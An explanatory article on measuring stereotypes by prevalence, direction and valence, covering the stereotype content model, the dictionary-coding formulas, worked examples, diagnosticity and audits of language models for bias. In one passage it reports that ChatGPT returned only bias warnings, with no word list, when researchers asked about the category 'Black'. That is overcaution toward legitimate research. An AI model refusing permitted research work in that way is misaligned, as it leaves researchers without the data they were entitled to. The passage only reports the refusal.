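# Stereotype prevalence and valence: measuring how often traits are attributed to a group, not only how favourable they are

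## What stereotypes are about and how favourable they are

Americans who rate nurses and doctors on numerical scales give the two groups similarly high marks for warmth and for competence. When the same people write down whatever traits come to mind, they describe nurses mostly in words about warmth and doctors mostly in words about competence. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022) reported both results in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*. The results are compatible because a person can believe that doctors are kind and still think first of how much they know.

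Psychologists use the word "stereotype" more loosely than people do in everyday speech, where it usually means a belief that is false, insulting or both. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) defines a stereotype as a characteristic associated with a social category, whether or not it is accurate or flattering. A social category is a kind of person that a society recognises, such as women, nurses, Hindus or the unemployed. Researchers choose which categories to study largely by asking the public. For *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues asked 31 people in Massachusetts to name, off the top of their heads, the types of people that society sorts into groups. Of these, 74% named Black people, 45% rich people and 10% welfare recipients. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske drew up a set of 87 categories from lists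 of this sort, and the later work on language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) uses the same set.

A trait's dimension is the subject it concerns. "Friendly" and "unfriendly" both belong to Warmth. Direction is which end of the dimension the trait is on, low for "unfriendly" and high for "friendly". Valence is how negative or positive the trait is, whatever its dimension. Prevalence is the share of the traits attributed to a category that concern a given dimension, whatever their direction. The psychologists who introduced the measure call it "representativeness". If people describe a group as "smart", "educated" and "unassertive", all three words count towards the prevalence of Competence, even though "unassertive" is at the low end. Nurses and doctors match in direction on both Warmth and Competence, and people view both groups favourably, but the two groups differ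 in prevalence.

People also hold an overall view of a category, from very negative to very positive. Researchers call this general valence and measure it with a separate question.

### Warmth and Competence

The stereotype content model, developed by Fiske and colleagues, assumes that a person needs to know whether a stranger means well (Warmth) and whether the stranger can act on their intentions (Competence). The two can vary independently, which gives four combinations, and stereotypes that are high on one dimension and low on the other are common. Fiske and colleagues thought that many social psychologists had missed a good deal by following the psychologist Gordon Allport in treating prejudice as a uniform dislike and looking for it only in unflattering stereotypes.

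Elderly people are the standard example of a group stereotyped as high in Warmth and low in Competence ("nice but dotty" in the 2002 paper). Rich people are seen as competent but cold, homeless people as low on both, and the middle class as high on both. The model links each combination to an emotion: pity for groups seen as warm but incompetent, envy for those seen as competent but cold, contempt for those seen as low on both, and admiration for those seen as high on both.

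In the first full study, 73 students and 38 other adults rated 23 groups from 1 to 5. Among the students, a cluster that included rich people, Asians and feminists averaged 4.04 for competence and 3.12 for warmth. A cluster with housewives, elderly people and blind people averaged 2.49 for competence and 3.62 for warmth. Roughly half of the groups had a mixed stereotype whichever way the researchers analysed the data. No cluster scored high on both dimensions. Fiske and colleagues attributed this to having asked only about out-groups, because they expected people to reserve high ratings on both for their own group, its allies and the cultural mainstream. The samples were small and came from one state, but Abele, Ellemers and colleagues (2021), in *Navigating the Social World*, report that the findings generalise to about 50 countries.

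Mixed stereotypes are hard to summarise by favourability alone. Two groups can score near the middle of a good-to-bad scale for opposite reasons, one because people like it but think it incompetent, the other because people respect it but think it hostile.

Warmth has two facets, Sociability (friendly, sociable) and Morality (trustworthy, honest), and Competence has two, Ability (competent, skilled) and Assertiveness (confident, assertive). The split matters because someone can be high on one facet of a dimension and low on the other. A person can be friendly but dishonest, for example. Abele and colleagues, who call Sociability "friendliness", report that speakers of English, French, German, Polish and Chinese all distinguish the four facets.

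### Beyond two dimensions

Researchers disagree about how many dimensions there are. *Navigating the Social World*, written by proponents of five competing models with two or three main dimensions each, tries to reconcile them. The agency-beliefs-communion model, one of the five, came from a study in which people judged how similar social groups were to one another, without being told what "similar" should mean. The researchers then checked which ratings best explained those judgements. Socioeconomic success did well, and so did Beliefs, a dimension running from progressive to conservative that the stereotype content model lacks. The proponents of the five models agreed on two fundamental dimensions, with Beliefs as a third in some contexts.

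Nicolas and colleagues had a more basic complaint about the stereotype content model. Its proponents expected from theory that Warmth and Competence would matter and wrote scales to measure them, so their studies could not detect dimensions that had no scale. Meanwhile, other researchers had been studying stereotypes about foreignness, illness or looks, generally one dimension at a time and for a few groups. Those stereotypes have their own consequences. For instance, beliefs about a group's health and emotions can lead to misdiagnosis.

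Nicolas and colleagues let people describe groups in their own words. Their first study had 400 American participants and asked about 43 groups. The researchers sorted the answers by computer, once by clustering words with related meanings and once with word lists prepared in advance. The word lists accounted for 86.4% of the answers. Both methods recovered the four facets of Warmth and Competence, along with much content that the facets do not cover.

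| Dimension | Example words |
|---|---|
| Sociability (Warmth) | friendly, fun, mean |
| Morality (Warmth) | honest, greedy, immoral |
| Ability (Competence) | smart, skillful, uninformed |
| Assertiveness (Competence) | determined, confident, lazy |
| Status | wealthy, poor, needy |
| Beliefs | religious, liberal, traditional |
| Emotion | sad, happy, anxious |
| Appearance | fat, small, attractive |
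| Health | healthy, disabled, sick |
| Deviance | different, normal, unique |
| Occupation | doctor, police, unemployed |
| Social groups | man, Black, old |
| Geography | foreign, Mexican, country |
| Family | daughter |

There are about fourteen dimensions, and the exact count depends on how the categories are drawn. The 2022 study put Family in a leftover category with art, science and insults. *What Are Chatbots’ Stereotypes About?* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2025) makes Family a separate dimension in a list derived from the output of four language models, but otherwise has the same dimensions. The clustering in the 2022 study produced 40 groups of words, which two of the researchers then labelled by hand and merged, and they say the boundaries could be drawn more finely. Deviance here means being unusual rather than breaking the law.

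The longer list also shows why direction and valence need separate names. In that first study, the two correlated above 0.73 for Sociability, Morality, Ability and Status, where the high end is generally pleasant. The correlation was lower for Assertiveness, at 0.41, because "aggressive" and "dominant" are at the high end along with "confident". For Beliefs it was 0.03, because the choice to put "liberal" or "conservative" at the low end is arbitrary, and people in general don't see either as the favourable one.

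### Rating scales and free listing

The older way to ask people about stereotypes is with a rating scale. Fiske and colleagues asked participants how competent, or how sincere, members of a group are "as viewed by society", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They said they were not interested in participants' personal beliefs. They wanted to record stereotypes that the culture shares, and to spare people the embarrassment of admitting they held them.

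In free listing, the researcher supplies only the group. In the first study by Nicolas and colleagues, each participant saw six groups and wrote six characteristics for each, in single words where possible. The instructions asked for any traits or descriptions that came to mind and, again, did not require participants to believe them. Nicolas and colleagues call the answers "spontaneous", meaning only that nobody had mentioned warmth, health or any other dimension beforehand, though participants still knew they were supposed to describe the group.

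A scale cannot measure prevalence because the researcher has already chosen the dimension. Everyone who is asked how warm doctors are will circle a number, including people who would never have mentioned warmth themselves. The average is a good measure of direction, but it doesn't show whether anyone had warmth in mind. Researchers have missed answers by using closed questions elsewhere in psychology too. Nicolas and colleagues cite studies of how people categorise faces of mixed Black and White ancestry. Researchers had usually offered "Black", "White" and "Multiracial" as the options, but participants who could write their own answer also put "Hispanic" and "Middle Eastern".

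One weakness of free listing is that its results depend on the length of the list, because people tend to write words about Ability early and words about Sociability late. When participants gave six answers per group, the shares were 15.7% for Ability and 16.2% for Sociability. In a second study, participants gave one quick answer at a time, and the shares were 18% and 11.6%. That study also used more groups and put people under time pressure, so list length may not explain the whole shift. Even so, a prevalence figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers participants gave.

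### Asking a language model

Rating scales also work on language models. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) scored six models on Warmth and Competence traits for 34 regional identities. In all six, regions that ranked higher on Warmth tended to rank lower on Competence. The rank correlation was strongest in Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (−0.56) and statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 (−0.16). So recent models show mixed stereotypes like those Fiske and colleagues described in people. Like the human ratings, however, these scores measure only direction, not how often either dimension would come up if a model described a region freely.

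Researchers need an equivalent of free listing for that, and there are two. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) used both.

The simpler method is to prompt the model. Nicolas and Caliskan asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, for 50 single-word characteristics that most Americans would think describe a given group. They asked about "most Americans" partly to match the instructions given to people and partly because blunter wording triggered more warnings about bias, though a blunter prompt led to the same conclusions. For "Black", the model returned only warnings, so they had to drop that category from the ChatGPT analysis.

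In a 2025 paper by Nicolas and Caliskan, the lists that models produced about groups on request predicted the content of stories the models wrote about the same groups. The models included ChatGPT 4.5. This is some evidence that such lists reflect how a model behaves the rest of the time.

The other method examines the model's embeddings instead of asking it questions. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence, so that related meanings lie close together. Nicolas and Caliskan used SBERT, a model whose embeddings are open to inspection, and compared the embedding of each category term, such as "nurse", with those of 27,075 general words. They removed near-synonyms (such as "teens" for "teenagers") and kept the 50 nearest words that remained. With this method, safety training does not filter the associations, and the model cannot refuse to answer. However, closeness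 in an embedding reflects which words tend to appear together in text, so a word can be close to "nurse" without describing nurses.

Either way the researcher ends up with 50 words per category and can code them just as if people had written them.

According to Nicolas and Caliskan, research on stereotypes in language models has mainly measured general valence, or how favourable the stereotypes are overall, because embeddings make that easy. Suppose an auditor testing a model for bias checks only whether the traits it attributes to nurses and to doctors are equally favourable. If the model describes nurses as "caring" and doctors as "brilliant", it passes, because both words are compliments. The audit misses that the model attributes different traits to the two groups.

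## How direction, valence and prevalence are computed

Researchers usually use dictionary coding to decide which dimension a word belongs to, such as Warmth for "caring" and Competence for "brilliant". They look each word up in validated word lists, one per dimension, which also record whether the word is at the low or the high end. The later studies of people and of language models share the lists that Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) built in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*.

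### The stereotype content dictionaries

Nicolas and colleagues started with words that earlier studies had used to measure Sociability, Morality, Ability, Assertiveness, Status and Beliefs. They added any missing opposites, which gave 341 words, and checked these against descriptions of 20 social groups by 201 Americans. Only 20.2% of the answers were on the lists, because people use many synonyms that no researcher had put on a scale, such as "robber" for the listed word "thief".

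To fill the gaps, they used WordNet, a database that links the senses of English words to their synonyms, opposites and other related words. They also searched the unmatched answers for topics they had missed. The final version has 14,449 words in 28 dictionaries, some of which later studies merge (for example, clothing and beauty into Appearance). It matched 77% of the original answers and 84% of those from a new sample.

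The lists contain unequal numbers of high and low words. Morality has 1,865 low words and 477 high ones, while Ability has 303 low and 611 high. Health is the most unbalanced, with 1,432 low words and 39 high, because English has many names for diseases and few words for being well. The imbalance may pull direction scores for Health downwards. This matters little when a researcher compares two groups on Health, because the same list applies to both, but it matters more when comparing a group's direction on Health with its direction on Ability.

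The dictionaries' scores agreed moderately with human judgement. In one test, 251 people described social groups in seven words each and then rated the same groups on scales. The direction of their words predicted their ratings, with a standardised coefficient of 0.36 for Warmth and 0.30 for Competence. In another, two people read 500 newspaper obituaries and rated the person described in each. Their ratings correlated with the dictionaries' direction scores at between 0.24 (Status) and 0.39 (Ability), except for Beliefs, where the correlation was 0.09 and not significant. Obituaries rarely criticise the deceased, which limits how well any method could do on them.

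Those tests checked direction, but the 2022 study provides a rough check on prevalence. Nicolas and colleagues had 402 participants sort their own answers into dimensions, and the participants put about 8% of their words under Morality. Dictionary coding had put 18.5% and 15.3% there in the two previous experiments. The comparison is loose because participants could choose only one of six dimensions for each word. Still, Morality has the longest word list, and it may well include words that people mean in some other way.

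### Coding a list of words

The researcher first cleans the words to match the dictionaries' format. For ChatGPT's answers, Nicolas and Caliskan made plurals singular, removed capitalization and replaced dashes with spaces.

Each word then gets two scores for each dimension. The first is 1 if the word is in that dimension's dictionary and 0 if it isn't. The second, direction, is +1 if the word is at the high end of the dimension, −1 if it is at the low end, and 0 if it is on the dimension but at neither end. A word that isn't on the dimension has no direction score. The published data keep the two scores in separate columns, according to *Dictionaries* (2024), the documentation for SADCAT, the software package that distributes the data.

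| Word | On Warmth | Warmth direction | On Competence | Competence direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sociable | 1 | +1 | 0 | missing |
| unfriendly | 1 | −1 | 0 | missing |
| smart | 0 | missing | 1 | +1 |
| unintelligent | 0 | missing | 1 | −1 |

Averaging each column gives the two measures:

**prevalence = words on the dimension ÷ all words**

**direction = (high words − low words) ÷ words on the dimension**

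If someone described a group with only these four words, Warmth and Competence would each have a prevalence of 0.5 and a direction of 0.

For people, researchers score each participant's answers about a group and average the scores over participants. A participant who wrote nothing about Warmth counts as zero in the Warmth prevalence average and is left out of the Warmth direction average. A participant who wrote one Warmth word counts as much towards direction as one who wrote four. For a model, researchers score each 50-word list and average over the terms for a category, such as "wealthy" and "millionaire" for rich people.

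Nicolas and Caliskan also deleted repeated words from each of ChatGPT's lists, which makes the human and model figures less comparable than they look. If thirty people describe doctors as "smart", that adds thirty Competence words. A model's list contains "smart" at most once, and it counts the same as the fiftieth word. The content of the answers also varied with their position in the list. In Nicolas and Caliskan's taxonomy study, Sociability accounted for 7.8% of ChatGPT's first answers and 17.5% of its fiftieth. They found that asking for fewer words would not have changed the overall results much, except possibly for Sociability.

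### Two groups with the same valence

Suppose a model produces 50 words for each of two groups. For Group A, 30 words are about Warmth, 10 about Competence, and 10 are neutral words about other things. For Group B, the Warmth and Competence counts are swapped. To keep the arithmetic simple, every high word has a valence of +1 and every low word a valence of −1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
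| Warmth words | 30 (24 high, 6 low) | 10 (8 high, 2 low) |
| Competence words | 10 (8 high, 2 low) | 30 (24 high, 6 low) |
| Other words, all neutral | 10 | 10 |
| Warmth direction | (24 − 6) ÷ 30 = 0.6 | (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6 |
| Competence direction | (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6 | (24 − 6) ÷ 30 = 0.6 |
| Overall valence | (32 − 8) ÷ 50 = 0.48 | (32 − 8) ÷ 50 = 0.48 |
| Warmth prevalence | 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 | 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 |
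| Competence prevalence | 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 | 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 |

Three fifths of the model's words about Group A concern Warmth, compared with one fifth of its words about Group B. An auditor who computed only direction and overall valence would find no difference between the groups.

The overall valence comes out the same because it is a weighted sum, with prevalence as the weights:

**overall valence = the sum, over all dimensions, of prevalence × average valence on that dimension**

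For Group A, the total is 0.6 × 0.6 for Warmth, plus 0.2 × 0.6 for Competence, plus 0.2 × 0 for the rest, or 0.48. Group B has a weight of 0.2 for Warmth and 0.6 for Competence, which gives the same total. In general, moving a share of the list from one dimension to another changes the total by that share multiplied by the difference in average valence between the two dimensions. Warmth and Competence have the same average valence here, so moving any share from one to the other doesn't affect the total.

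Different kinds of trait can have similar valence. In the lists that Nicolas and Caliskan collected from ChatGPT, words about Ability had an average valence of 0.33 and words about Sociability 0.22, on a scale from −1 to +1. Replacing 20 Ability words in a list of 50 with Sociability words would greatly change what the description is about, but it would lower the overall valence by less than 0.05, which is barely noticeable.

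When the dimensions differ more in valence, prevalence does affect overall valence, but the auditor can't tell that prevalence is the cause. If Competence direction were 0.2 for both groups instead of 0.6, overall valence would be 0.40 for Group A and 0.24 for Group B. The model would appear to describe Group B less favourably, even though it describes both groups equally favourably on each dimension.

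The same example shows why words unrelated to a dimension must have no direction score on it. If they scored 0 instead, Warmth direction would be 18 ÷ 50 = 0.36 for Group A and 6 ÷ 50 = 0.12 for Group B. A difference purely in prevalence would then look like a difference in direction.

### Where valence scores come from

A word that is high on a dimension isn't always a compliment, so researchers score valence separately. To score people's answers, Nicolas and colleagues combined several sentiment dictionaries, which rate how positive or negative words are. For example, "attractive" scores 0.96 and "unfortunate" scores −0.97. A word can have a valence even if it isn't on any dimension. These ratings often come from software trained on other kinds of text, such as product reviews, so they may be noisier than the direction scores.

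Treating a high direction score as favourable is fairly safe for Sociability, Morality, Ability and Status, where direction and valence are closely correlated. It is riskier for Assertiveness, where the correlation is only moderate. In people's descriptions, words about Assertiveness and Ability had almost the same direction (0.30 and 0.31), but the Ability words were favourable on average (0.14) and the Assertiveness words were not (−0.03).

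For political and religious Beliefs, direction measures how conservative or religious a description is, not how favourable it is. Direction and valence are practically unrelated on this dimension. For example, "religious" has a direction of +1 and a valence of −0.03, while "liberal" has a direction of −1 and a valence of 0.1.

Nicolas and Caliskan measured general valence separately from the word list. They asked people and ChatGPT to rate how American society views each category, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). For SBERT, they measured whether the category's embedding was closer to those of positive words or negative words. They report that, in the taxonomy study, the average valence of the words ChatGPT listed explained 24% of the variation in its ratings. So a model's word lists and ratings are related, but an auditor can't substitute one for the other.

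People's overall ratings also merge Warmth and Competence. In *Integrating the stereotype content model*, Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt (2013) had 73 Americans rate 23 groups for warmth, competence and overall evaluation. Warmth and competence were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. Overall evaluation correlated 0.80 with warmth and 0.48 with competence, and the two together explained 79% of its variation. An overall rating is thus a good guide to the two directions combined, with warmth counting for more, but neither direction can be recovered from the rating alone. Prevalence can't be recovered either, because the scales did not measure it.

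### Reading the scores

Prevalence is a share of a list of fixed length, so the more words are about one dimension alone, the fewer are left for the others. If 30 words out of 50 are about Warmth alone, no more than 20 can be about Competence. Nicolas and colleagues use this limit to explain why groups with a high prevalence of Warmth tend to have a low prevalence of Competence. Nicolas and Caliskan found a similar pattern when they compared people with ChatGPT. The more Competence words people used for a category, the fewer Warmth words ChatGPT tended to give it (a correlation of −0.26).

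A low figure for Competence therefore means that other subjects took up most of the list. It doesn't mean that anyone doubts the group's competence, and the association may not even be weak, since a longer list might have included it. For the same reason, "more Warmth" and "less Competence" are partly the same finding, so an auditor shouldn't count them as independent evidence of bias.

The dimensions don't strictly compete for words, because a word can belong to more than one. "Extroverted" fits both Sociability and Assertiveness, and a word in two dictionaries counts in full towards each. (When researchers combine Sociability and Morality into Warmth, they count a word that is in both only once.) In ChatGPT's lists, the prevalences that Nicolas and Caliskan give for the four facets of Warmth and Competence add up to 70%, but only about 54% of the words were about Warmth or Competence. Because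 of this overlap, the weighted sum in the worked example is exact only if each word has a single dimension.

Direction becomes less reliable as prevalence falls. If no words are on a dimension, direction is undefined because the formula divides by zero. With only one word, direction will usually be +1 or −1, which looks like a strong stereotype but may be due to chance. Suppose the words are random draws from a large pool in which 80% are high and 20% are low, so that the true direction is 0.6. The standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is then about 0.15 with 30 words, 0.25 with 10 and 0.57 with 2. These figures are a rough guide because a model's list isn't a random sample.

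In the dictionary study, the direction of people's words about religion did not significantly predict how religious they rated the groups. Nicolas and colleagues think this is probably because so few answers mentioned religion. An auditor who finds no difference in direction between two groups on a rarely mentioned dimension may have had too few words to detect one.

Looking up single words also discards their context. In running text, a plain word count treats "not friendly" as friendly and sarcastic remarks as sincere. Asking for one-word answers mostly avoids those errors, but it prevents people from qualifying their answers. A person who thinks teenagers are kind to their friends and rude to everyone else has to write "kind", "rude" or both. Some words also have senses that the dictionary isn't meant to cover. "Setup" is in the Morality dictionary because it can mean framing someone for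 a crime, so it is misclassified when the writer means a piece of equipment.

Nicolas and Caliskan reported in 2025 that some prompts and some models differ in how often particular dimensions come up. Comparisons between groups are therefore safest when the same model described each group in response to the same prompt, in lists of the same length.

### Scoring similarity instead

Dictionary coding is all or nothing, so "sociable" and "extroverted" each count as one Sociability word, although "sociable" is closer to the concept. Embeddings can measure how close each word is.

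In the 2022 study, Nicolas and colleagues averaged the embeddings of typical words for a dimension to get a single embedding for that dimension. They scored each answer by its cosine similarity to that embedding, a number from −1 to 1 that is higher when two embeddings are more alike. For the main dimensions, they used equal numbers of high and low words, so that the score would reflect whether a word is about the dimension rather than whether it is high or low on it. The average similarity of a group's words to Warmth is therefore a graded version of Warmth prevalence.

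Every word about people bears some resemblance to every dimension, and the similarity scores bunch together. "Friendly", for example, scores 0.73 for Sociability and 0.59 for Beliefs, while "religious" scores 0.61 and 0.82. Averaged over all the answers, the scores ranged only from 0.29 for Geography to 0.47 for Ability. The order of the dimensions was still much the same as with the dictionaries, which is some reassurance that the dictionary results don't depend on exactly which words are on the lists.

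Other researchers use embeddings to measure direction. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021) defines one axis from cold to warm and another from incompetent to competent, and places text along them. This method doesn't measure prevalence, because a description in the middle of the warm–cold axis might present the person as lukewarm or might be about something unrelated to warmth, such as the person's height.

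Embeddings also carry biases from their training text. Nicolas and colleagues found that words for social identities, such as "gay", can score as fairly close to Morality as well as to Social Groups. They suggest this is because people on the web often moralise about social groups, and because some use "gay" as an insult. An auditor who used embeddings to measure bias in a language model would therefore be using a tool that had picked up similar biases from similar text. Nicolas and colleagues expect dictionaries to be much less prone to this problem, because the words came from published research and WordNet, but they don't claim that the dictionaries are free of it.

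## Other meanings of representativeness and of how often a trait is attributed

"Representativeness", the original name for prevalence, was an unfortunate choice because psychologists already used the word for something else. Plainer phrases, such as "how often people attribute a trait to a group", are not much clearer. They could mean how many people mention the trait, how many members of the group supposedly have it, or how many words in a description are about it. These figures can differ widely for the same group.

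### Resemblance and diagnosticity

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how closely that person resembles a typical member. People may guess that a quiet man who loves books and order is a librarian rather than a salesman, although there are far more salesmen. In this sense, a man in a cardigan can be very representative of the popular picture of a librarian even if people rarely mention clothes when they describe librarians, and the prevalence of Appearance is therefore low.

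Tversky and Kahneman later tied the idea to frequencies. In 1983 they wrote that an attribute is representative of a class if it is "very diagnostic", by which they meant that it is much more frequent in that class than in a relevant comparison class. The economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, turned this into a formula:

**diagnosticity = share of the group with the trait ÷ share of the comparison group with the trait**

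A trait can be highly diagnostic of a group and still be rare within it. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, but if 2% of people elsewhere do, red hair has a diagnosticity of 5.

Bordalo and colleagues use the ratio to explain why stereotypes exaggerate. They assume diagnostic traits come to mind most easily and that people therefore give them too much weight. In one version of the model, a person raises each type's diagnosticity to a power that sets the strength of the distortion, multiplies it by the type's true share, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With a power of 1, the Irish example works out as follows.

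| | Red hair | Other hair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Irish people | 10% | 90% |
| Share of comparison group | 2% | 98% |
| Diagnosticity | 5 | 0.92 |
| Irish share × diagnosticity | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Believed share of Irish people | 38% | 62% |

The person ends up believing that 38% of Irish people have red hair, nearly four times the true figure. The belief has what psychologists call a kernel of truth, since red hair is more common among the Irish, but it greatly overstates how many of them have it.

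The distortion is most misleading when two groups are very similar. In the 2010 census figures that Bordalo and colleagues use, 17.4% of Floridians were 65 or over, compared with 13.1% of all Americans. Florida differs most from the rest of the country in this age group, so people think of it as a state of pensioners, even though the largest age group in both Florida and the country as a whole was 20 to 44.

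Diagnosticity also depends on the comparison group. In a laboratory experiment, Bordalo and colleagues showed participants a collection of everyday objects next to a second collection. They then changed only the second collection, which made some types of object in the first much more distinctive. Participants gave higher estimates of how common those types were in the first collection, although it had not changed.

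Prevalence can be measured without a comparison group, and it can be high where diagnosticity is low. Suppose a model lists 50 words for doctors and 50 for engineers, and 30 in each list are about Competence. Competence then has a prevalence of 0.6 for doctors but does not distinguish them from engineers. If the lists also contain four Health words for doctors and one for engineers, Health is four times as common in the description of doctors but makes up only 8% of it. An auditor can divide one group's prevalence by another's in this way, but the result is a ratio of words in two descriptions, not of people in two populations.

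### What percentage of the group

McCauley and Stitt (1978) measured stereotypes with a similar ratio, but based it on beliefs instead of population figures. They asked people what percentage of Germans are industrious, for example, and what percentage of all the world's people are, then divided the first figure by the second. This diagnostic ratio was above 1 for traits that fit the stereotype of Germans, such as "industrious" and "nationalistic", but not for "ignorant" or "impulsive".

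The diagnostic ratio does not show the percentages it is calculated from. Someone who thinks that 60% of Germans and 40% of all people are industrious gets a ratio of 1.5, and so does someone who thinks the figures are 3% and 2%. The ratio also measures something different from prevalence. Someone who believes that nurses are exactly as honest as everyone else gets a ratio of 1, but may still write "honest" when asked to describe nurses, and that word counts towards the prevalence of Warmth.

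Researchers also commonly measure a stereotype by the numerator alone, which is the share of group members that people believe have the trait. Psychologists have long argued about whether people treat a trait as typical of a group because they think many members have it, or because they think a larger share of members have it than in some other group. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they usually make the same prediction. If people think that 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a trait, both accounts imply that they will call it typical of A.

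Krueger, Hall and colleagues (2008), in *Attribution and Categorization Effects in the Representation of Gender Stereotypes*, statistically separated the share of a sex believed to have a trait from the believed difference between the sexes. They analysed the answers of 184 American undergraduates about 12 traits, including "tender", "dominant" and "reliable". The students estimated what percentage of women and what percentage of men had each trait, and rated how typical it was of one of the two. (Krueger and colleagues call the estimated percentages "prevalence", although they are shares of people, not of words.) The researchers then checked how closely each student's typicality ratings followed the believed share and the believed difference, holding the other constant in each case.

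When people were asked only how typical a trait was of women, or of men, the believed share had more than twice the effect of the difference. When they were asked about women "compared with men", or the reverse, the two had equal effects. So people can take a comparison group into account, but they do so much less when not asked to.

This counts somewhat against the idea that stereotypes consist mainly of what sets a group apart. But perceived prevalence alone can't explain free listing, because people who listed whatever they believed to be most common in a group would describe nurses as having lungs. All 12 of Krueger and colleagues' traits vary from person to person, so the students never judged whether a universal trait was typical. A reasonable guess is that people first narrow the list to traits worth mentioning, which involves some comparison, and then rely mostly on how common they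 think those traits are.

### Generic sentences

People rarely state a percentage when they talk about a group. They say "nurses are caring", which linguists call a generic sentence, meaning a statement about a kind of thing without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". Generic sentences don't commit the speaker to a particular frequency. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although male ducks and ducklings don't lay any, so most ducks may well not lay eggs. Someone who agrees that nurses are caring might think that nearly all nurses are, that a higher proportion are than in other jobs, or that nurses ought to be.

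In *The Psychology of Stereotyping* (2004), the psychologist David Schneider uses an imaginary conversation to discuss a woman named Janice, who knows that only a minority of gay men are effeminate. It seems odd to say that she holds the stereotype that gay men are effeminate, but she may still wrongly assume that each gay man she meets for the first time will be. A researcher who asked her only for percentages would get a correct estimate and miss the stereotype.

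A one-word answer in a free listing is like a generic sentence with the group left out. If 60% of a model's words about nurses concern Warmth, we can't infer what percentage of nurses it would say are warm. An auditor who wants that estimate has to ask for it directly.

To find the true share of group members who have a trait, a researcher needs data about the group itself, such as a census. Bordalo and colleagues report that studies of beliefs about race and gender have found both underestimates and exaggeration, with many beliefs roughly accurate, while beliefs about age groups and political parties tend more clearly to be exaggerated. They quote Schneider's summary that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate". Prevalence can't be checked for accuracy in this way, because no fact about nurses determines how many of the words used to describe them should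 concern Warmth.

### Consensus

Consensus is the share of people who attribute a particular trait to a group. A belief about nurses that nearly everybody shares is of more interest than one that a single person holds. Katz and Braly (1933) measured consensus in the classic early study of stereotypes. They gave 100 Princeton students a list of adjectives and asked which were typical of each of ten ethnic and national groups. The more students who chose the same adjective for a group, the stronger the stereotype.

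Consensus is the share of people who mention a trait, while prevalence is the share of all their words that concern a dimension such as Warmth, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten people each write five words about nurses. If all ten write "caring" and nothing else about Warmth, consensus on "caring" is 100%, but the prevalence of Warmth is only 0.2. If each person instead writes five Warmth words that nobody else uses, consensus on each word is only 10%, but the prevalence of Warmth is 1.

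The question format also matters. Nicolas and colleagues point out that a checklist tests whether people recognise a stereotype, whereas free listing tests whether they recall it unaided.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the share of repeated runs, or of different models, that produce the same trait. A high share across runs of one model shows that its output is stable, but not that independent observers agree. In this respect, 1,000 runs of one chatbot are closer to repeated answers from one very consistent student than to answers from 1,000 students.

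### Extremity, accessibility and variability

Extremity is how far a group's position lies from the middle of a dimension. On a competence scale from 1 to 5, a group with an average rating of 4.8 is more extreme than one with 3.5. Extremity differs from prevalence, although the two are easy to confuse because both seem to describe how strong a stereotype is. For example, people can give doctors the highest rating for warmth and still describe them mostly by their competence.

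Dictionary coding doesn't measure extremity either, because "competent" and "brilliant" both score +1 for Ability. An auditor would need intensity ratings for each word, or a rating scale, to distinguish mild praise from superlatives.

Accessibility is how early or how quickly a trait comes to mind. Nicolas and colleagues measured it by the position of a word in a participant's list and, in a speeded task, by the time before the first key press. Prevalence doesn't depend on order or speed, so a dimension can be common but slow to come to mind, or rare but quick, as words about Beliefs were in the speeded task. The two measures differ less when lists are shorter. If each person gives only one answer, prevalence is the share of people whose first thought concerned the dimension.

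With a language model, an auditor can replace response times with each word's position in the list or, where the developer makes it available, each word's probability of being the model's first answer. Response times are not much use here because they depend mainly on the hardware and the length of the output.

People also differ in how much variety they see within a group. Judd et al. (1995), who studied how Black and White Americans perceived their own and each other's group, distinguish two parts of this. The first, perceived stereotypicality, is how far people think a group has the traits that fit its stereotype and lacks those that contradict it. Researchers typically measure it by asking for percentages, so it is close to the believed share. The second is how widely people think members are spread around the group's average. The two can be nearly unrelated. For example, two people might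 rate nurses as equally kind on average, though one thinks all nurses are fairly kind and the other thinks some are extremely kind and others are cruel.

Prevalence doesn't capture either view, since both people could fill half of their lists with Warmth words. If the second person also wrote "cruel", direction would fall, but an auditor couldn't tell whether the drop reflected a belief that some nurses are warm and others cruel, or two conflicting ideas about the typical nurse.

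### Language models and political parties

Researchers have also applied Kahneman and Tversky's sense of representativeness to language models. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether models exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans in the way Bordalo and colleagues describe in people. The six models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

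The study used a long-running American election survey in which voters place themselves on an issue, usually from 1 to 7, and also say where they would place each party. Jeoung and colleagues asked each model the party question 20 times for each of ten issues. This let them compare where a party's supporters put themselves, where people in general put the party, and where a model put it. These were the averages on health insurance, where 1 means a government plan and 7 means private insurance:

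| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' own positions | 4.90 | 3.10 | 1.80 |
| People's guesses | 5.13 | 2.88 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Gemini | 6.30 | 1.10 | 5.20 |

People exaggerated the gap slightly, and the models more than doubled it.

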